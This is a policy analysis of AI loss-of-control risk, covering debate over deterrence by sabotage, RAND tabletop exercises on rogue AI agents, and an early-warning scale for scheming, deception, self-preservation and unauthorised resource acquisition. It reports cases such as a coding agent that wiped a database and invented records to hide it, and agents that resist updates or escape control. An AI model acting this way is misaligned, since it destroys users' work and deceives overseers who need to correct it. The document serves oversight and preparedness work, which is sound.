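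Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger exists anyway, but this is only a partial defence. The threat of sabotage will not restrain a project that rivals cannot see, whoever is to blame for the secrecy. Inspections would help, but the inspected country has to agree to them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that fear of sabotage would persuade governments to agree. This could happen between two countries that each want to inspect the other's data centres, but it is less likely while one of them has a large lead and believes it can keep that lead secret.

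Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that an AI project grows gradually, whereas a nuclear strike is a single event. The United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so even if China could see the project, it might never find a moment that clearly justified an attack.

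Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence recursion is a usable red line, because disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival country were engineering the next generation by themselves. They concede that "AGI" is too vague a threshold, but deny that deterrence needs a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Delaney similarly argues that Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down.

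The examples show that a vague threat can deter an act that everybody recognises as hostile. AI research is different because companies do it openly and for profit. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most leading AI companies plan to automate their research. Their red line would therefore forbid what these companies consider a normal business goal, and a company could approach the line gradually by reducing human involvement.

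David Abecassis, another critic, thought a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. They add that if the start of a recursion proved too late to serve as a warning, governments could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

MAIM works best if recursion improves AI fast enough to alarm a rival but slowly enough for the rival to act. Delaney pointed out that China might notice too late if AI improved too quickly, but that if progress were too slow, China might expect to catch up, perhaps by stealing the American model, and see no need for sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that one country could gain a decisive lead at all, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied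 that recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one.

### Whether sabotage would work without starting a war

Current AI projects are easy targets. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the most advanced ones need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful countries could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer would prefer to spend on research.

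Mowshowitz was less confident. He expected human saboteurs to become less useful as AI took over more of the work and checked it for errors, and cyberattacks to become harder once developers took defence seriously. Developers keep backups, and he could not see what a delay of a few months would achieve. That depends on how people use the time. Six months might be enough for a rival to catch up or for two governments to begin talks, but probably not to work out how to control superintelligence.

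*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which generally favours deterrence over racing, argues that the situation would also become dangerously unstable if a project were secure enough to resist cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, because missile strikes would then be the only threat left. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security must fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology but weak enough for other governments to watch the project and disrupt it.

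These requirements bring two parts of the strategy into conflict. Nonproliferation calls for better protection of model weights, while deterrence works best if foreign intelligence services can still get into the laboratories. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of security. Few American officials would welcome advice to leave American companies open to Chinese spies, and Gladstone had wanted much tighter security for these same companies.

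The most serious objection to MAIM is that sabotage could lead to war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that a country with poor intelligence about a rival's progress might attack too early. They also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, as Delaney notes, so the victim may see an attack as more aggressive than the attacker intended.

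Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. To keep sabotage limited, they want governments to agree in advance on which steps would follow which provocations, and to begin with mild steps. "Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. But the United States, China and Russia could respond to sabotage with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have, so the comparison is better evidence that sabotage can work than that it can stay limited.

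The comparison with Iran also shows how MAIM differs from the nuclear doctrine it is named after. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to prevent a rival from finishing its project. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that victims of sabotage may not know whom to blame and that retaliation is unreliable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, reasonably, that MAIM needs neither attribution nor retaliation, because a developer who expects sabotage has the same reason to hold back no matter who carries it out.

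But a threat to prevent is weaker than a threat to punish. As Rehman and colleagues pointed out, a country loses roughly as much by giving up its project as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that threats aimed at recursion would push it towards safer methods. Refusing to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures. These are good reasons to expect some restraint, but they don't show that no country will dare to try. They also bring back the risk of escalation, since the stronger measures are the most likely to start a war.

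### Whether states would believe the threat

According to Mowshowitz, MAIM can deter governments only if they believe that another major power takes superintelligence seriously, that it will attack a project that comes close, and that the attack will either succeed or lead to total war. He thought a government could easily tell itself that nothing important was happening. Countries have seldom attacked to stop a weapon in development, and North Korea gambled correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. He worried most that the other side would not believe a real threat, because the sabotage would then happen without having deterred anything.

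Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it, so they do not first need to be convinced about superintelligence. Many American security analysts already know the argument, and Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. Views of what is acceptable can also change; mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

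This is persuasive about preparation but less so about the decision to attack. An agency can routinely prepare a cyberattack on a data centre, but a head of government has to order it and accept the consequences. Delaney notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that the present kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. In the worked example, they would choose a low value of *q*, so sabotage would not seem worthwhile. China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so the United States might think it was bluffing.

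Delaney tries to put the whole dispute into numbers. He assumes that the United States is ahead and divides the prediction into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this about 70 percent.
2. If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. He gives this about 60 percent.
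3. If both are true, the United States will back down to avoid a world war. He gives this about 60 percent.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25). Delaney's figures are one researcher's judgement, and small changes to them shift the result considerably. At 80 percent for each claim, it would be about 51 percent. Most of his doubt is about what governments would do, since only the first claim concerns what superintelligence could accomplish. Loss of control plays a small part in that first claim. Delaney counts a superintelligence that escaped American control as no better for China than an American victory, because it could disempower both countries.

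The probability of losing control matters much more when he asks whether MAIM is desirable. Someone who thinks that nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept the risk of an attack that forces one. Someone who expects the technical problems to be solved anyway, or who fears nuclear war more than loss of control, will prefer to avoid the confrontation. The probability hardly matters in the worked example, which is about a rival's motive, as long as the rival has little to lose from sabotage. But it may be the most important number for anyone deciding whether to encourage such a system.

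### What deterrence offers an American official

MAIM presents loss of control as a threat that one country poses to another. This suits security officials, who are used to assessing what a rival is building and how to stop it. They can treat an uncontrollable Chinese AI much like any other dangerous Chinese project.

The idea is harder to apply to American companies. If the United States is ahead, as Delaney assumes, its own companies are the most likely to lose control of a superintelligence, and under MAIM it would be up to China to stop them. No American official would choose to rely on a Chinese cyberattack to keep an American laboratory safe. The paper's other safeguards do apply to American companies, but they are less developed than its plan for deterrence. An official who wanted to prevent an American company from losing control would need domestic rules, or at least an emergency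 plan.

Two of the three RAND critics went on to propose alternatives. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China practise mutual restraint, reassure each other and become more resilient, so that neither feels it must strike first. Karl Mueller worked with David Frelinger, Jackson's earlier co-author, on *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). The paper also draws on the Cold War, but on the measures that made each side less vulnerable. It proposes strengthening the AI ecosystem so that a country has less to fear if a rival gets AGI first. This would not threaten anyone's research or disrupt American progress. Resilience would also help a country cope with a limited AI accident, but it would help much less against the permanent loss of control that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear.

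Some measures would help under any of these strategies, whether or not a government wants its rivals to be able to sabotage its data centres. Delaney recommends research on verification, further work on alignment, and making the government more aware of AI risks so that it monitors American developers more closely.

### Wang's warning in November 2026

Wang left Scale AI in June 2025 to become Meta's first Chief AI Officer, and he leads its superintelligence laboratory. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay on X, "Superintelligence is Arriving". An Anthropic mathematician had just announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's Claude model. Wang took this as a sign that AI would soon automate AI research, which he considered much less demanding than such a proof.

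He wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta AI Chief Warns Humanity About Risks of Rapid Superintelligence*. This is essentially the 2025 paper's intelligence recursion. He found it equally hard to imagine control over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open question. He thought the industry would probably have to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* noted that he did not say whether Meta was on that path.

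The essay drew complaints that it contained no solutions. iProUP's *El jefe de IA de Meta advierte que la humanidad podría perder* (2026) reported that Wang had not specified any restrictions or controls. It also reported that the commentator Megyn Kelly had asked why industry leaders were only now raising the alarm about tools their own companies had helped create. Kelly's complaint is unfair to Wang in one respect, since he had put his name to a similar warning 20 months earlier. But in 2025 he was advising governments about other people's projects, and by 2026 he was running one that a rival might want to sabotage under MAIM.

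He replied the next day that the dangerous path was "not inevitable", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reprinted. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months to work on safety and had signed a voluntary accord with its competitors. He also repeated a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to have AI improve itself. Such a limit would address recursive self-improvement more directly than anything else in his two posts, but outsiders would have to trust each company to comply unless they could check how it used its chips.

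## Exercises, emergency plans and warning signs for loss of control

By 2025, some analysts had moved from arguing about whether an AI system would escape control to asking what officials would do if one did. Governments already plan this way for earthquakes and epidemics, without knowing when the next one will come. An early example, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), therefore borrowed from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. It put loss of control first among three scenarios that the federal government should be able to detect and respond to. At RAND, Smith and colleagues added that the effects of AGI could be so large and uncertain that the government probably cannot deal with them mainly through rules made in advance. Because they expected policy to develop through crises instead, it made sense to rehearse one.

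Private donors paid for most of this work. RAND initiated its exercise itself and, as with Jackson's study, paid for it from its own income and donations. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that drew up a list of warning signs, and Founders Pledge supported a preparedness report from CNAS. The Canadian government was more directly involved. Its Privy Council Office co-hosted the full-day exercise behind *AI National Security Scenarios* in spring 2025.

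### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the results that October. Each run was a two-hour tabletop exercise in which participants discussed how to respond to an invented crisis. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Participants did not have to prepare.

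The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first turn, players learn that a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

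The 50 players were 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Seven of the officials were or had been principals. The mix varied widely between runs. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience, but only one of the 12 in the third did, and nine of the others were junior analysts. RAND invited current officials from the intelligence agencies and the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce.

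### Responding without knowing who attacked

In every run, players' choices in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | Part they saw for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
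| AI agent acting alone | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Partner whose help is needed at once |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing for help with a runaway program. Players therefore also looked for "no-regret options", measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible. They wanted to strengthen cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

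All four groups doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest machines, but did not know which those were or whether the manufacturers, many of them foreign, would cooperate. They had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures.

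Players stopped arguing about who the attacker was once they learned that AI agents were responsible, but they still had no good way to fight back. Every group wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group also thought cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks this coordination would need. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

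Smith and colleagues drew three priorities from the discussions: the ability to analyse AI models and cyberattacks rapidly, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before a crisis. Many players thought existing capabilities were insufficient even for the first turn. They thought that by the second turn the agents might have spread so far that an effective response would be nearly impossible.

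The finding about attribution is the most important for security officials because it links loss of control to a danger they already take seriously. A president who mistook an AI accident for a Chinese attack could start a war with China, the country whose help the United States would need most. Deterrence by sabotage would make this mistake more likely, since a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project might at first look much like an accident.

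RAND's players got a definite answer after one week of game time, but real investigators may need longer. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS preparedness report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from November 2025, describes how Chinese state-backed hackers breached Microsoft's cloud systems in May 2023. Microsoft was still giving the wrong cause that September, and a government review board did not publish its findings until April 2024. If an AI incident took that long to explain, officials would have to rely on the no-regret measures for months.

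### What four games can show

The exercise provides no evidence of how likely loss of control is, because RAND wrote loss of control into the scenario. It is also weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do, because two-thirds of the players were analysts, nobody faced real consequences, and the team made small changes to the scenario between runs.

Even unanimity among four groups is weak evidence that nearly all groups would agree. If 70 percent of all the groups RAND might have assembled would ask for a channel to China, four groups chosen at random would all ask for one about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). RAND's groups also heard the same briefing, which makes agreement even more likely. The sample is small for the series. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a later scenario about an AI-generated virus ten times with 119 participants, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics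 of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations altogether.

Small games are better at finding gaps. If experienced officials ask for a list of systems to disconnect first and none of them knows of one, the gap is worth investigating even if only four groups have noticed it. Such a list might still exist in an office where none of the participants had worked. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that some contingency planning may already be under way inside the government.

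Two other sets of exercises support the same conclusion, though neither is fully independent evidence. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026), also from RAND, found that governments in the games depended on whatever the developer chose to share and that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. IST ran two exercises and concluded that policymakers know much less about loss of control than laboratory staff do, but it had designed the exercises to test that suspicion.

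Rich Girven, another RAND researcher, describes the games as a way to bring structured feedback into a field that is still largely speculative. The feedback comes from people reacting to a story, not from an actual AI system. RAND planned to improve on this by repeating the scenario and giving players new tools, such as rapid attribution. Comparing groups with and without a tool would provide much better evidence of whether the government should pay for it.

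### RAND's proposals for detection, escalation and coordination

Somani and colleagues published RAND's study of emergency preparedness three months before the exercise report. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight. This definition requires neither AGI nor a hostile motive, so an emergency manager could apply it to systems that companies already sell.

The warning signs in the study are capabilities that could undermine control, such as an AI deceiving people, acting to avoid shutdown or copying itself without human help. Researchers had found early signs of these in advanced models. But experts disagreed on which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which signs are best to watch.

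Detecting loss of control depends mostly on developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards with few independent checks. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, and people can modify an open model without anyone watching. Somani and colleagues therefore want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, develop standard tests, share more information and track large computing resources.

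The study found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and companies' published safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a problem. An engineer who sees a model behaving dangerously may not know whether to tell a manager or call the government. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. They say governments should consider making companies report serious risks and incidents, and should give employees protected ways to raise concerns. They also recommend that developers, government departments and the national institutes that test AI coordinate across industries and borders.

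Firewalls and malware detection may not contain an advanced system, and other measures may fail if the system has already gained control of significant resources. The study recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures, and calls for more research into which measures would work.

Of these proposals, governments could probably adopt the threshold soonest. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as harm comparable to a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This is consistent with the top tier of China's disaster-relief plan and with the definition of catastrophic risk in California's 2025 law on advanced AI. Emergency agencies already think in such terms, and the 26 deaths in RAND's scenario would roughly qualify. But agencies that wait for this threshold will respond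 late, because an agent could spread quietly through 500 companies without causing enough harm to meet the definition. To act earlier, officials need a trigger based on what the system is doing.

### Playbooks for policy and for incidents

Egan and colleagues mention loss of control only briefly, alongside automated cyberattacks and threats to biosecurity, but most of their recommendations would apply to it. They distinguish a policy playbook, which lists the legal powers the government could use if a new danger appeared, from an incident playbook, which covers who does what once something has gone wrong.

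The case for preparing policy in advance is that normal procedure is too slow. A new federal regulation typically takes two to three years. In January 2025 President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan, which his administration delivered 180 days later. According to Egan and colleagues, the length of software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled in that time.

Plans also go out of date. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantively revise it until late 2024, when it released a draft update that was still not final in November 2025. Egan and colleagues want regular exercises to keep such plans current, with AI companies taking part because they will probably be among the first to notice an incident. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had already held two AI exercises in 2024 and used both to write guidance on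 AI cybersecurity. The first included the FBI, the National Security Agency and OpenAI.

Agencies also need to agree on what counts as an AI incident. CNAS suggests a definition that separates attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and cases where an AI failure or misuse endangers infrastructure or national security. These categories are sensible for reports filed afterwards, but in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, nobody could have told whether the event was an attack that used AI or an AI failure. A playbook with a separate procedure for each category would therefore also need one for incidents whose cause is unknown.

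The same confusion may hide early warnings, because investigators may not realise that AI was involved. Egan and colleagues propose an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and the power to demand information from companies. An earlier board for cyber incidents had part-time members and no such power, and it completed three investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

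CNAS presents all this as a way to protect American leadership in AI. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but after it and Chernobyl, the United States stopped approving new nuclear reactors for more than 30 years. A similar reaction to an AI accident could slow American AI development, so an official who mainly wants to stay ahead of China has a reason to prepare for one, even if he thinks extinction scenarios are absurd.

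### Indications and warning applied to AI

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology published a report proposing an early-warning system for loss of control. Steven Kelly, one of its three authors, had worked for the FBI and then directed cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council. The report drew on interviews, the institute's two exercises, and four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts. The institute argued that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. The rest of the report covers the warning signs to watch for.

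The method, indications and warning, comes from the early Cold War, when intelligence analysts watched for troop deployments and preparations for missile launches. An indicator is something that analysts decide in advance to look for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. IST lists seven indicators for AI:

- **Scheming:** pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to obey.
- **Manipulation:** finding and exploiting vulnerable people.
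- **Deception:** systematically causing people to believe false things.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, tools or help beyond what people have allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** learning a goal that works in training but causes harm elsewhere.
- **Drift:** gradually becoming less safe over time.

IST states that all seven have already appeared in experiments, research or commercial use, but the evidence is uneven. IST assigns none of its 11 groups of documented cases to unauthorised resource acquisition, although a test in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA seems to fit. It counts security flaws in AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation, though they look more like ordinary malfunctions. IST also concedes that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet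 exist. Its indications are therefore reasons to investigate but do not prove that people are losing control.

### One incident through five levels

IST turns the indicators into a scale with five levels of severity above a baseline of 0, at which AI systems work normally. It based the scale on systems including Britain's terrorism threat levels and the American military's DEFCON. The table applies the scale to a hypothetical AI agent that electricity companies use to schedule repairs.

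| Level | IST's main criteria | The repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests | In a laboratory test, the agent reports an inspection that never took place. |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree | One electricity company discovers a false inspection report. |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across deployments; two or more indicators together | Several companies find false reports, and the agent has also kept access that they told it to give up. |
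| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; concealment; measurable harm | False reports are common. The agent has hidden them and resisted an update, and a line that it never had inspected fails and blacks out a town. |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; corrections ineffective; harm on a large scale | Engineers cannot remove the agent, and power cuts spread to hospitals and water supplies. |

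The scale is useful in practice because each level can be matched to a response. At Level 2 the company might go back to human inspectors and tell the developer. At Level 3 a regulator could warn every other user, and at Level 4 the companies could disconnect the agent and run the grid manually. IST left such measures mostly to later publications. Beyond a certain point on its scale, operators can restore a safe state only by destructive means, such as scrapping the equipment.

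The levels are hard to apply to small incidents because IST measures how widespread a behaviour is and how serious it is on a single scale. IST discusses the coding agent that wiped a company's database in 2025 and then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the damage. As an isolated incident, it belongs at Level 2. But IST finds three indicators in it (deception, self-preservation and scheming), along with concealment, and the company lost data. These are marks of Level 4, and IST does not make clear how many of them a case needs to reach that level. Apollo Research puts the same incident in its mildest category, deviation. An official who received a Level 4 warning about one lost database would probably pay less attention to the next warning.

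IST takes no position on the current level, but its own evidence ruled out Levels 0 and 1 even before the incidents of summer 2026, because the database incident happened in real use.

### Gradual onset and false alarms

IST's executive summary says that loss of control is "most likely to emerge gradually rather than instantaneously", as AI systems gain influence over social and economic life and over people's decisions. The body of the report says only that it may emerge gradually. Both statements rest on the judgement of IST's working group. IST gives the hypothetical example of an AI that distributes humanitarian aid and is rewarded for speed. In a country with little capacity to check, the AI might neglect hard-to-reach people for a long time without anyone noticing.

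If IST is right, officials will have time to act but may never find the right moment, because each step will look much like the one before and people will come to depend on the system in the meantime. Delaney had raised a similar problem for deterrence by sabotage. If IST is wrong, and a system improves or spreads within days, the middle levels of the scale may pass before anyone has met to discuss them. IST itself warns that companies may already have deployed a dangerous system widely by Level 4, that AI may act faster than people can respond, and that future systems may escape control in ways nobody has listed.

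Cold War analysts could photograph tanks and ships, which are expensive to move and hard to hide. Much of the evidence about AI is inside private companies, and some of IST's indicators are already common in systems that have done little harm. A common sign makes a poor alarm, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 AI systems in use are heading for serious loss of control. A warning sign appears in 90 percent of the dangerous systems and 5 percent of the others:

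- 90 dangerous systems show the sign (0.9 × 100).
- 4,995 other systems also show it (0.05 × 99,900).

Fewer than 2 percent of the alarms (90 of 5,085) are then about a dangerous system. This is a good reason for IST to give weight to several indicators in one case. If officials wait for a second sign that is equally reliable and independent of the first, 81 dangerous systems and about 250 others will show both, and about 24 percent of alarms will be correct, but officials will miss 19 dangerous systems instead of 10. The share of correct alarms will rise less if the signs tend to occur together for harmless reasons, as deception and concealment probably do.

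Better information would help more than a longer list of warning signs. IST's working group wants continuous monitoring after release because one-off tests will not be enough for future systems, and Somani and colleagues want independent checks on what developers report. Both proposals require access that companies may not give voluntarily.

### Whether planning for emergencies weakens prevention

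Preparing for loss of control overlaps in practice with preventing it, although a government that prepares is partly planning for its own prevention to fail and might have spent the money on prevention instead. Somani and colleagues include alignment research, stronger protection for model weights and documented safety arguments among their recommendations. Egan and colleagues estimated the cost of a staff of 100 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models. The staff would include 35 specialists in fields such as cyber and biology and 20 evaluation scientists, but nobody specifically for incident response.

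Competition for staff is more serious at the centre's present size. It received only $10–20 million in fiscal year 2025, while its British counterpart was due to receive $88 million the following year. RAND's players wanted rapid analysis of unfamiliar AI models in a crisis, and the centre is the natural part of the government to provide it. The same few experts would have to run the exercises, respond to emergencies and test new models before release.

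A plan can also give officials too much confidence. The CNAS approach of playbooks, exercises and reviews suits an incident that people can contain, such as the repair agent at Level 3. It offers much less against AI agents that have already spread worldwide, which many of RAND's players thought they could not stop. Nearly all the useful work against such an incident has to happen before the agents escape, much of it inside the companies that build them.

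## Intelligence, congressional and White House assessments in 2026

Researchers wrote most plans for an AI emergency, hoping that officials would use them. In 2026 officials stated their own views: the intelligence agencies in March, the cyber security agencies of five allied countries in June, and the House Intelligence Committee at the end of August. All of them treated AI mainly as a tool for hostile states, criminals and terrorists. The closest any of them came to discussing loss of control was one ambiguous sentence from the Director of National Intelligence. In the autumn a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, added "model control and accountability" to the agenda.

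### The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026

The Annual Threat Assessment is the intelligence agencies' yearly public account of threats to the United States. The National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), prepares it with all the agencies (ODNI 2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, presented the latest edition to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. She told the senators that she was conveying the agencies' assessment and not her own opinions (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Gladstone and RAND could not claim to speak for the government in this way.

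*ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Marissa Wang, 2026) lists the assessment's three parts as the homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors". The second part covers AI and quantum computing. In *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) sees a structural shift towards treating technology as a contest between powers, with AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national strength.

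The table compares three editions' statements about AI. It relies mostly on Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), with a detail about China's military from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

| Edition | What foreign states do with AI | AI in weapons and war |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Authoritarian governments may use it for fake content, mass surveillance and repression | It might help to develop chemical weapons, and materials that strengthen Chinese or Russian forces |
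| 2025 | China wants to be the most influential AI power by 2030, and its military probably plans to use language models to write fake news and imitate people | Russia is pioneering AI on the battlefield, especially against drones |
| 2026 | China is the "most capable competitor" and is spreading AI at home and abroad | AI has influenced targeting in recent conflicts, and people must engineer out the dangers of autonomy before wide deployment |

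The 2025 entries all concern what Beijing and Moscow do with AI, whereas the 2026 warning about autonomy concerns a danger that could come from the technology itself, even when the United States is using it. But Defense One describes it as a warning about warfare, and the remedy is careful engineering before deployment. This resembles the 2021 commission's view of AI as equipment that the armed forces must make reliable, and it has the same weakness with systems that recognise when they are being tested.

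In an earlier edition, the agencies were more worried about proliferation. According to AIP's *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, they thought AI and biotechnology were spreading so fast that it was hard for companies and governments to shape norms, and that the technologies could widen access to weapons of mass destruction. This concern overlaps with Gladstone's case on weaponization but not its case on misalignment.

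Defense One found no meaningful mention in the 2026 edition of AI in disinformation or election interference, which intelligence chiefs had discussed at length in 2024. Fake content had not become rarer, but policy had changed. The Trump administration had closed a State Department office that worked on the problem and pressed social media companies to moderate less. Gabbard said that the assessment follows the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy. The agencies may therefore still think a subject dangerous even if the assessment omits it, and this applies to loss of control as much as to disinformation.

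### One sentence about human control

Gabbard discussed AI after migration, drug cartels, terrorism, missiles, cyberattacks and the Arctic. She said it would be critical for humans to stay in control of how AI is used and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

The first part is about what people do with AI. The second part could refer to autonomous weapons, such as a drone that selects its own targets, or to any AI system that acts against Americans without anyone directing it, which would be loss of control. She probably meant weapons, because she added "across all domains", a military expression for land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and then immediately discussed weapons design and targeting. But she described the machines as committing the violations and named no enemy operating them, so a listener who already feared rogue AI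 could reasonably have heard an official acknowledgement of it.

The sentence also differs from the rest of her statement. Gabbard introduced most of her claims with "the IC [intelligence community] assesses" and often said how likely something was. She also gave numbers for some threats. For example, the agencies expect the number of missiles that can threaten the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. When she discussed machines that act autonomously, she gave no likelihood or date and said only what it would be critical to do. An official could quote the sentence to support almost any AI policy but could not use it to decide how much to spend.

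Wang describes the assessment as covering the most critical threats of the coming year. That scope does not fully explain why it gives so little space to loss of control, which many people place further off, because the agencies looked nine years ahead for missiles, which they could count. That year also included the summer of 2026, when AI agents acted on outside systems during tests.

Gabbard's statement was much clearer about misuse. She expected AI to speed up cyberattacks and cited an August 2025 operation in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort governments, health services and religious institutions. This was misuse because people chose the victims and wanted the money. Defense One calls the operation Chinese, though the statement as delivered names no country.

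Critics of the assessment did not ask for more about loss of control either. The National Interest (2026) praised it as sharper than the intelligence analysis in the administration's strategy documents, but complained that it hedged on the most pressing threats: current cyber operations by adversaries, the most likely crisis over Taiwan, and the situation in Europe.

### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

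The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026 the leaders of its cyber security agencies issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), which the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, posted as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They predicted that the most advanced models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

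That forecast was much more definite than anything Gabbard had said about AI in March. It concerned capability, and the harm the agencies expected from it was misuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* quotes their explanation that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation.

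Suppose a hospital needs 30 days to install a security update, and attackers need 45 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. The hospital finishes 15 days before the attackers are ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the hospital is exposed for 25 days, even though its staff work as fast as before. AI can also help the hospital find and fix flaws, as the agencies pointed out, but someone still has to install the update without interrupting patient care.

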